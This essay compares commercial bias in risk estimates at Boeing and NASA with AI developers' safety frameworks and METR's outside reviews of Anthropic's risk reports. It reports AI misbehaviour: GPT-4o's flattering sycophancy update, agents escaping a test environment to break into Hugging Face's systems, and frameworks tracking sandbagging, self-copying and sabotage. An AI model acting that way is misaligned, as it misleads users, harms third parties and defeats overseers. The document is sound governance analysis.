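A financial stake can also affect whether anyone makes a careful estimate. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, faulty data from a single sensor activated flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

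Engineers seeking approval for an aircraft label each possible failure by the severity of its effects, from minor to catastrophic, and a more severe label requires more analysis. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes internal documents that show how much these labels depended on assumptions about pilots. According to a Boeing email of May 2014, a failure of MCAS would be "minor" if the cockpit alerted the crew and "major" if it did not. Boeing had considered a dedicated light to warn when MCAS failed to switch on, but decided against it. The 2014 email had described a related system, speed trim, as "not all that reliable", but the company later explained that the existing light for speed trim covered the same function.

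The crashes involved the opposite failure, in which MCAS switched on when it should not have. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot faced this in a simulator, took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's engineers recorded that a typical pilot reacted in about four seconds. The estimated severity of the failure therefore depended on how quickly Boeing assumed a pilot would react. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in successive versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, which had no specific rule requiring Boeing to disclose it.

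The label "new" also affected how closely the FAA looked. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasizing it as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training, and its chief engineer for the program had listed MCAS among the threats to that goal.

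The FAA examined features of the MAX in 88 documents called issue papers, none of which specifically addressed MCAS. An international team of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA would probably have required one on MCAS if its technical staff had fully understood the software, and that the paper would likely have identified the danger that MCAS could overpower the pilots' main control for raising the nose. Instead, the FAA delegated to Boeing the final approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, a few months before the agency certified the aircraft in March 2017.

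Boeing disputes the Committee's interpretation, saying its employees repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The Committee acknowledges that some documents did so. The Committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The case also has no control group, so it cannot show how Boeing would have described MCAS if scrutiny had carried no financial cost.

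Still, the 2013 minutes are a kind of evidence that the Challenger record lacks, because they were written years before the accidents and give cost and training as reasons for choosing a label. The employees apparently wanted to avoid extra work on a system they considered safe, and nothing in the minutes suggests that they thought MCAS was dangerous. The extra work might have shown them that it was. An organization can underestimate a risk this way even if nobody falsifies a number or reasons badly about the evidence they have.

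### Failures too rare to check

In Gujarat, engineers could check a reading within days, and the German banks' predictions could be compared with outcomes within a year. These checks allowed the researchers to measure the bias and the regulator to pay auditors for accuracy. Neither is possible for estimates of a catastrophe that may not happen for decades.

Checking the banks' estimates can require a lot of data. In the safest group of loans, the banks predicted about 6 defaults per 10,000 loans per year, and about 53 occurred. The researchers could detect the gap because the group contained nearly 60,000 yearly loan records. A bank with only 135 such loans, one for each flight in the shuttle's history, would have had about an even chance of seeing no defaults in a year, and so no sign that its estimate was nine times too low.

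Bias may well be worse where nobody can check the estimates, since the German banks understated risk most on the loans where supervisors were least likely to notice. But neither study measured estimates that nobody can check, and a catastrophe can also ruin the organization that underestimated it, which gives that organization a reason to be careful that a Gujarat auditor did not have. The errors in both studies were also far smaller than NASA's. The same-firm comparison, which best isolates the incentive, found estimates less than a third too low, and even the factor of nine is far below NASA's factor of a thousand. A financial stake could explain a gap as large as NASA's only if it affects estimates much more strongly when nobody can check them, or if something else, such as the lack of any calculation, also contributed.

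## Whether commercial incentives bias which AI failures developers treat as credible

An AI developer has to decide which catastrophic failures to consider before it can estimate how likely they are. If it leaves one off the list, nobody has to test for it, set a threshold for it or build a safeguard against it. NASA had put the booster joint on its critical items list, so people could at least argue about the joint's classification and waiver.

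Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish these lists in safety frameworks. These policies name the severe risks a company tracks and the safeguards each one triggers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks, the first from September 2023. Most use thresholds. For example, a company tests whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and if the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it.

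The company that sells the model also writes the framework, chooses most of the tests and judges the results. The German banks that estimated their own default risk had a similar conflict of interest, but researchers could check their estimates against actual defaults. For AI developers, evidence of bias has to come from their documents, their current and former staff, and a few episodes.

### What the frameworks track

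OpenAI set its current criteria for assessing AI dangers in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Dangers that OpenAI understands less well go into "research categories". These include a model copying itself without permission, bypassing safety mechanisms, or sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

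The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers only "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as threats to human existence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months and must explain in it how it chose the risks it assessed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs the Gemini models, starts from "the main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm".

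| Failure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Help with cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked |
| AI that automates AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that works against its developers | Research categories | Tracked | Tracked |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | Not tracked | No threshold | Tracked |

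The three companies build similar products and can read the same research, yet they disagree on three of the five rows. The choice evidently depends a good deal on judgment, so commercial interests could influence it, although the disagreement does not prove that they do.

OpenAI lists more risks for regulators than it tracks under its own Preparedness Framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

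### Where incentives could enter

Incentives could first affect which failures a company lists. OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable is sensible, because nobody can tell when an untestable threshold has been crossed. But it excludes the dangers people understand least, and a company partly controls which dangers are measurable by choosing which tests to fund. NASA's written case for the booster joint similarly left out temperature.

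OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger, but the 2025 version does not. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but a persuasive model is also commercially valuable, so an outsider would want to see those reasons.

Incentives could also affect a company's estimate of how likely a listed failure is. None of the three frameworks sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Each company decides whether its own model has reached a threshold, and Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective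 than we would like". It then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required such an analysis only for models past the threshold.

The best evidence of pressure on these judgments comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, reaching the next capability thresholds would have required defenses against government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he saw no plausible way to build the defenses in time without something like a pause, possibly for years, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities".

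Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure. That assurance is weaker evidence than his admission that the pressure exists, because people often don't notice how a conflict of interest affects them. The admission also supported the change he was advocating, so it isn't entirely neutral. Still, nobody has found a document from before the Challenger accident in which a NASA manager described the pressure on his own risk estimates so plainly.

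Finally, incentives could affect how much evidence it takes to delay a release. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards against help with weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had no proof that the risk was high, and still had no compelling evidence of this more than nine months later, after a randomized trial. The burden of proof was the reverse in the Challenger teleconference, where the engineers had to prove that the joint would fail.

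Karnofsky applies a different standard to a pause. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can't show that the risk is low or convince others that it is high, and he doesn't think Anthropic should commit to stopping alone in that zone. So the company accepted an affordable safeguard on the basis of doubt, but would want more than doubt before pausing and risking its place in the industry. That may be the right policy, but it is also what we would expect if commercial cost affected the standard of proof.

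### The case that the bias is real

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies face the same organizational dynamics that NASA faced before Challenger. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and look for each in AI development.

| Mechanism | In the shuttle program | At AI developers, according to Barkett and colleagues |
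|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A target of 24 flights a year | Competition among a few companies and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | 24 flights without a loss | Models that pass their tests and cause no disaster after release |
| Structural secrecy | An 18-page analysis of O-ring damage shrank to one chart | Safety teams' findings may not reach or influence those who decide on releases |
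| Weak independent oversight | Safety staff depended on the programs they oversaw for money | Companies write, apply and enforce their own rules |

Production pressure and weak oversight are easy to document, but the evidence for the other claims is weaker. Barkett and colleagues write that AI companies have reversed the burden of proof just as NASA did, but three of the four works they cite in support were published in 2018 or earlier, before any company had a safety framework. They rely largely on the public departures of safety researchers as evidence of structural secrecy.

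Those departures are important, but they seem to fit Perrow's account of Challenger better, in which people with authority heard an objection and overruled it. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and criticized it for putting products ahead of safety, was an executive there and the head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, so his warning did not get lost on its way up. Daniel Kokotajlo left after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and William Saunders, another former employee, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Former employees who speak out are not a random sample of the staff, so their accounts are better evidence that serious disagreements existed than of who was right.

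In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five AI safety frameworks issued between December 2023 and March 2025. All three are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superhuman AI likely to end in disaster. They found that the companies listed dangers they could foresee but did not estimate the total risk, including dangers nobody had thought of. None of the five frameworks had a process for assigning probabilities or stated how much risk the company would accept.

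Collman and colleagues also object to how the companies treat test results. A test that fails to find a dangerous ability shows only that the testers didn't find it. Later users may draw out abilities the testers missed, and a capable model might hide what it can do. To illustrate the problem, they added missing qualifiers to the companies' sentences, such as "we believe" in Anthropic's statement that a safety standard was appropriate for all its current models.

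They suspect that these gaps exist because an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. That motive is plausible, but their evidence is the gaps themselves, which inexperience could also produce. They acknowledge that they can only guess at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism behind the gaps. They also cite NASA as a mature organization that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. But NASA learned to do this properly only after it had lost a shuttle, and its earlier estimate of 1 in 100,000 shows that a numerical estimate can still be wrong.

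Part of this criticism is out of date. Since February 2026, Anthropic has required its risk reports to assess overall risk and disclose any significant risk a model poses.

### Rules that depend on competitors

All three companies allow for competitors being less careful. AiNews reported in 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Google may count a release as adding little risk if other available models are about as capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic may use a similar argument, but it must then publish its comparison with competitors. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must also approve the risk report.

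Suppose five companies each offer a model that would help an attacker, and the attacker needs only one. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another, so each company can truthfully say that its own release adds almost nothing to the danger, even though the five releases together create all of it. This argument is hard to resist because it is logically sound. NASA could not have made it, because no competitor would have launched Challenger if NASA had refused.

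Companies have also interpreted their own rules generously. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases documented by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on the MASK test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company said the rule did not apply to a model meant for coding.

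In February 2026 OpenAI released its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher reads that rating as requiring safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability. As with the label on Boeing's flight-control software, the amount of scrutiny depended on how the company classified its product. Gallagher is a critic and the companies dispute her readings, but no outside body was responsible for settling such disputes before release.

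### The sycophancy update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which it published on 2 May, describes the release decision and what went wrong in unusual detail.

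The model flattered users partly because OpenAI had added a training reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the problem before. It gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

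Boisjoly was in a similar position when he could not quantify his concern about the cold. Both organizations had measurements that favored going ahead and no agreed way to weigh an expert's unmeasured doubt against them. OpenAI's measurements were also closely related to a commercial goal, since users who like a model are likely to keep using it. That goal could influence the decision without anyone suppressing a warning.

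The episode differs from Challenger in important ways. The testers had a vague impression, while Thiokol's engineers had a physical explanation and recommended against launching. OpenAI could also undo its mistake within days. It then promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release even when the user data looked good, which gives doubts like the testers' a formal role. But OpenAI's framework did not classify sycophancy as a catastrophic risk, so the episode is evidence about how the company weighed doubt, but only indirect evidence about how it would treat a risk the framework does classify as catastrophic.

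### Why AI developers may differ from NASA

AI executives talk about catastrophe far more freely than NASA's managers did. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If commercial incentives simply pushed companies to play down danger, these executives would not have signed it.

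But the statement was about AI in general, while NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was about the next flight. An executive can believe that AI might one day destroy humanity and also that this month's model is safe to sell. Commercial pressure would most directly affect the second belief.

Warnings can also be good for business, because they make a product sound powerful and help a company recruit people who worry about the same dangers. Barkett and colleagues note that talking about safety is part of some companies' commercial identity. If so, companies might admit more readily that a model is dangerously capable than that it is unreliable or out of their control. All three categories that OpenAI tracks are things a powerful model could do, which fits this prediction, but the requirement that a danger be measurable would produce much the same categories. Anthropic and Google both track the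 risk of models working against their developers, which counts against the prediction.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is better evidence against simple underreporting. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had come to that conclusion only the night before. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The announcement also advertised what Astra could do, but the added safeguards were a real burden on OpenAI.

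AI companies give internal critics more protection than NASA gave its engineers, at least on paper. Anthropic's staff can report violations of its policy anonymously, and at least 200 employees see each risk report unredacted. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. It also records and explains each revision of its policy. But its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually make the final decision, and they can still overrule a critic who has these protections.

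Another objection is that normalization of deviance requires a norm. NASA's engineers could measure the booster joint against its original design, but AI developers have no comparable standard. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes normal. That may be true, but it also makes the theory much harder to test, since almost any practice could then count as drift.

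The companies' own published rules are a partial substitute because they show when a company has changed its mind, although a company that wrote a poor rule in 2023 ought to change it. Barkett and colleagues accept that "consistency is not proof" and that the departures and revised policies also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions.

### Whether revisions follow evidence or competitors

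Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether companies that revise their frameworks are learning or normalizing deviance. If they are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitors' moves, become more permissive and rely more on exceptions for competition. Barkett and colleagues suggest coding the frameworks' full history this way but have not yet done so. Two revisions from 2026 show how the test might work.

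Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February removed its commitment to pause development on its own if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Its stated reason was that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The change counts as normalization under the proposed test.

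Karnofsky presents the revision as a result of learning. He writes that he had pushed for it for about a year because the old policy was badly designed, and that it was not a response to a new belief that current models are dangerous or to a recent loss of hope in regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes one flaw in the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Removing that incentive could make the company's risk assessments more honest. But Karnofsky had learned how the rules affected the company, whereas the test requires new information about the danger.

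In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some readers thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another pointed to Karnofsky's and the chief executive's financial interest in the company. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically.

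Anthropic's rewrite fits Vaughan's account of the O-rings poorly. Anthropic did not argue that the danger must be small because earlier releases had gone safely. It kept strict safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry but said it could not promise to follow them alone. The closest NASA parallel is the 1983 waiver for the booster joint, which also kept a rule while making an exception to it. Anthropic was more open about its exception and added risk reports and a role for outside reviewers. It also said it had not yet faced the situation the exception was for.

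OpenAI's revision is more consistent with learning. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and Astra's test results as signs of growing risk and described stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing certain training runs.

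Astra's test results are the more informative of the two triggers, because OpenAI acted on a warning that only insiders had seen. A company can hardly ignore an incident like the break-in, which damaged someone else's systems, and NASA also tightened its rules after accidents. How much the rewrite changes will depend on its final text, including whether OpenAI keeps the provision about less careful competitors.

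Smaller revisions can be harder to classify. In May 2025, the same month it put its stricter safeguards into use, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for them so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get access by tricking the model than through a theft by one of a few employees. Karnofsky has since written that protecting against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but because Anthropic dropped the requirement just as it became due, people can reasonably ask which reason came first.

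Google's April 2026 revision added lower thresholds for some dangers and raised the recommended security for others, but it loosened the rule on when an updated model needs a new assessment. Gallagher quotes the earlier framework as calling for one whenever a model gained "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The April version adds a second condition, that Google believes the change could undermine its case for accepting the risk. Two months earlier, the Midas Project had questioned Google about releasing a much-improved version of a model based on its predecessor's evaluation. Google's list of changes mentions only "more detail on our risk management process", so a study that relied on the companies' own summaries would probably miss the looser rule.

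## What outside reviews of an AI developer's risk estimates found

Feynman could compare the estimates of NASA's managers and engineers only after Challenger was lost. The evaluator METR has compared Anthropic's published risk estimates with some of the company's private evidence while people were still using the models.

The arrangement began with a trial run in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a report for Anthropic on whether its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They called the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts as well as the public text for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and it warned that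 the process would not work if a developer tried to game it.

These reviews exist because Anthropic agreed to them, so they cover a developer that is unusually willing to let outsiders check its work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable review of a risk estimate by OpenAI or Google. METR did test OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. In early 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. Both assessments are useful, but they were METR's own and don't show how well a company's estimate holds up. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for automating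 AI research as "not reached" (FutureSearch, 2026), which may well be correct.

A developer with weaker evidence would have a stronger incentive to refuse a review, so the flaws METR found at Anthropic are no reason to think that Anthropic's estimates are worse than its competitors'.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered four dangers. One was that AI could automate research and so speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to produce more dangerous AI before anyone was ready. Anthropic rated this risk "very low". The report's summary described Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, as "far from" being able to fully automate research, but the detailed section claimed only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point and that the risk was low "for the time being".

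Anthropic could no longer rely on most of its tests of Opus 4.6's ability to work alone, because the model scored near the maximum on them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

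Anthropic gave METR its unpublished list of questions and described how it had followed up on the answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that five of the 16 respondents had at first given an answer that implied a higher chance. Anthropic contacted those five again by direct message and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no.

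The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

METR graded its objections by how much they mattered. A "significant" issue added real uncertainty without overturning the main conclusion.

| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer was "<50%" | The true belief could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent | Significant |
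| One missing answer counted as a no | The published result was inaccurate | Significant |
| Staff judged AI's effect on their own work | METR's own trials with software developers had made it doubt such judgments | Significant |
| Anthropic re-contacted only the five | People may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey | Minor |
| Wording referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" | It hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
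| Only 16 people answered | The sample was small | Minor |

Anthropic's defenders could point out that replacing an entry-level researcher is a much lower bar than automating research entirely, so someone could give a 40 percent chance of the first and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. But METR also objected to the next step in the argument, because AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could be much faster even if people still chose the direction.

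METR agreed with the "very low" rating, mostly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

As a result of the review, METR also expected Anthropic to correct the report by mentioning the missing answer and adding the word "modest", which the survey had used and the report had dropped.

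### The survey and Feynman's poll

Feynman asked three engineers and their manager at Marshall how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail, and their answers ranged from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 100,000. All four would have ticked "<50%" on Anthropic's form, so NASA could have reported that its staff agreed even though their estimates differed by a factor of 500.

Feynman pressed Lovingood, who had given the most reassuring answer in his poll, whereas Anthropic went back to the employees who had given the most worrying answers in its own. Checking whether a surprising answer comes from a misunderstanding is reasonable, but some of the other 11 employees might have misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. Nobody went back to them, so the follow-up could only lower the estimate.

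METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five respondents, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. What it described was milder than the Thiokol caucus, where managers overruled engineers who had not changed their minds. Anthropic had also disclosed the five answers in its technical documentation for Opus 4.6, so an outsider could learn about the disagreement within weeks. Lovingood's colleagues, by contrast, wrote down their estimates only because a member of an accident inquiry asked them to.

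The two surveys are only partly comparable. Feynman asked about the probability of a failed flight, while Anthropic asked about a model's ability, which is only one step toward a catastrophe. Anthropic surveyed only its own employees. It didn't compare managers with researchers, so the survey can't show whether Anthropic's leaders were more optimistic than their staff, which is the comparison that made Feynman's poll famous.

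### When a safe record is evidence

In its March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities.

This looks like the inference Feynman attacked, in which each safe landing became a reason to expect another. But a quiet period can be good evidence if a real danger would probably have caused visible trouble by then. Suppose a model that could automate research had a 90 percent chance of revealing this within a few months of release. A few quiet months would then cut the odds that it has the ability by a factor of ten. If the chance were only 10 percent, they would cut the odds by just a tenth. The shuttle's 24 safe flights were weak evidence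 of safety for the same reason.

The argument is fairly strong for automated research, because many users had Opus 4.6 and anyone who got it to replace a research team would have had good reasons to use that ability and talk about it. The argument is weaker for sabotage, which might be rare, go unnoticed, or depend on circumstances that had not yet come up. Even so, the lack of dramatic new abilities is some reassurance about sabotage, since a model that often fails at long tasks is less able to cause a catastrophe by itself.

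METR also treated small failures differently from NASA. When a scorched O-ring held, NASA counted it as a success. METR noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's own assessment had missed and took it as a sign that there might be more.

Still, a record of public use can only accumulate after release, so it couldn't have justified the decision to release Opus 4.6. It also doesn't show that a stronger model is safe, just as the shuttle's flights in warmer weather didn't show that a launch in the cold would be safe. METR limited its April conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and excluded the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A model used only inside the company has no record of public use at all. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had such a model, which appeared to be more powerful than its best released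 one.

### The ratings of August 2026

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered February to July, raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (called "sabotage" in February) from "very low" to "low". According to Axios, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because it was less certain. Mulloy did the opposite on the night before Challenger's launch, when he treated a lack of proof as a reason to go ahead.

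Anthropic also revised a rating it had published. In February it had called the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It later discovered that the filters meant to block such help had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors who rated the models' answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 133 million exchanges and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict.

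Anthropic's assessors didn't know about the gap, which is enough to explain that mistake without any bias in how they judged the evidence. METR had not reviewed the weapons sections, and a reviewer who worked only from the report would have missed the gap too. The case is closer to structural secrecy than to a biased estimate. Anthropic published the error, although doing so damaged its reputation somewhat.

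The rating for automated research shows how hard it is to track estimates expressed in words. A commentary on the new edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating as unchanged at "low", but held with less confidence because the model had become too capable for the best tests. In the February edition, however, the rating was "very low" in the summary table and "low" in the supporting text, so whether the estimate rose depends on which of the two is used for comparison.

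### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic had replaced its threshold for automated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the new threshold, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input. The new threshold can be crossed while people still direct the work, so it partly addresses METR's objection to the February argument.

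In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and Brinsa (2026) describes the differences in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

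In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

The public sentence was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was still some way off.

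### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

On the same day, METR published a second, larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

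The part of the case that METR could publish uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

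METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, so someone could believe both that the pace of progress has roughly doubled and that AI has not yet doubled it. This allows a more charitable reading of Anthropic's August sentence, although METR's guess was for October and Anthropic privately thought the factor might exceed two.

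The study also considered staff opinion, which this time pointed toward faster progress. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks the estimate is less absurd than it sounds. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so a large speed-up in their own work produces a much smaller speed-up in overall progress. Using a simple economic model, she estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would require researchers to work roughly four to nine times faster at first, and perhaps ten times faster after several months, as the easy ideas run out. She calls this estimate very uncertain.

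### What readers could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

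METR's terms of access varied between reviews, and greater access came with heavier redaction.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, April 2026 | The report, the survey questions and other private material | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report only | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
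| Acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

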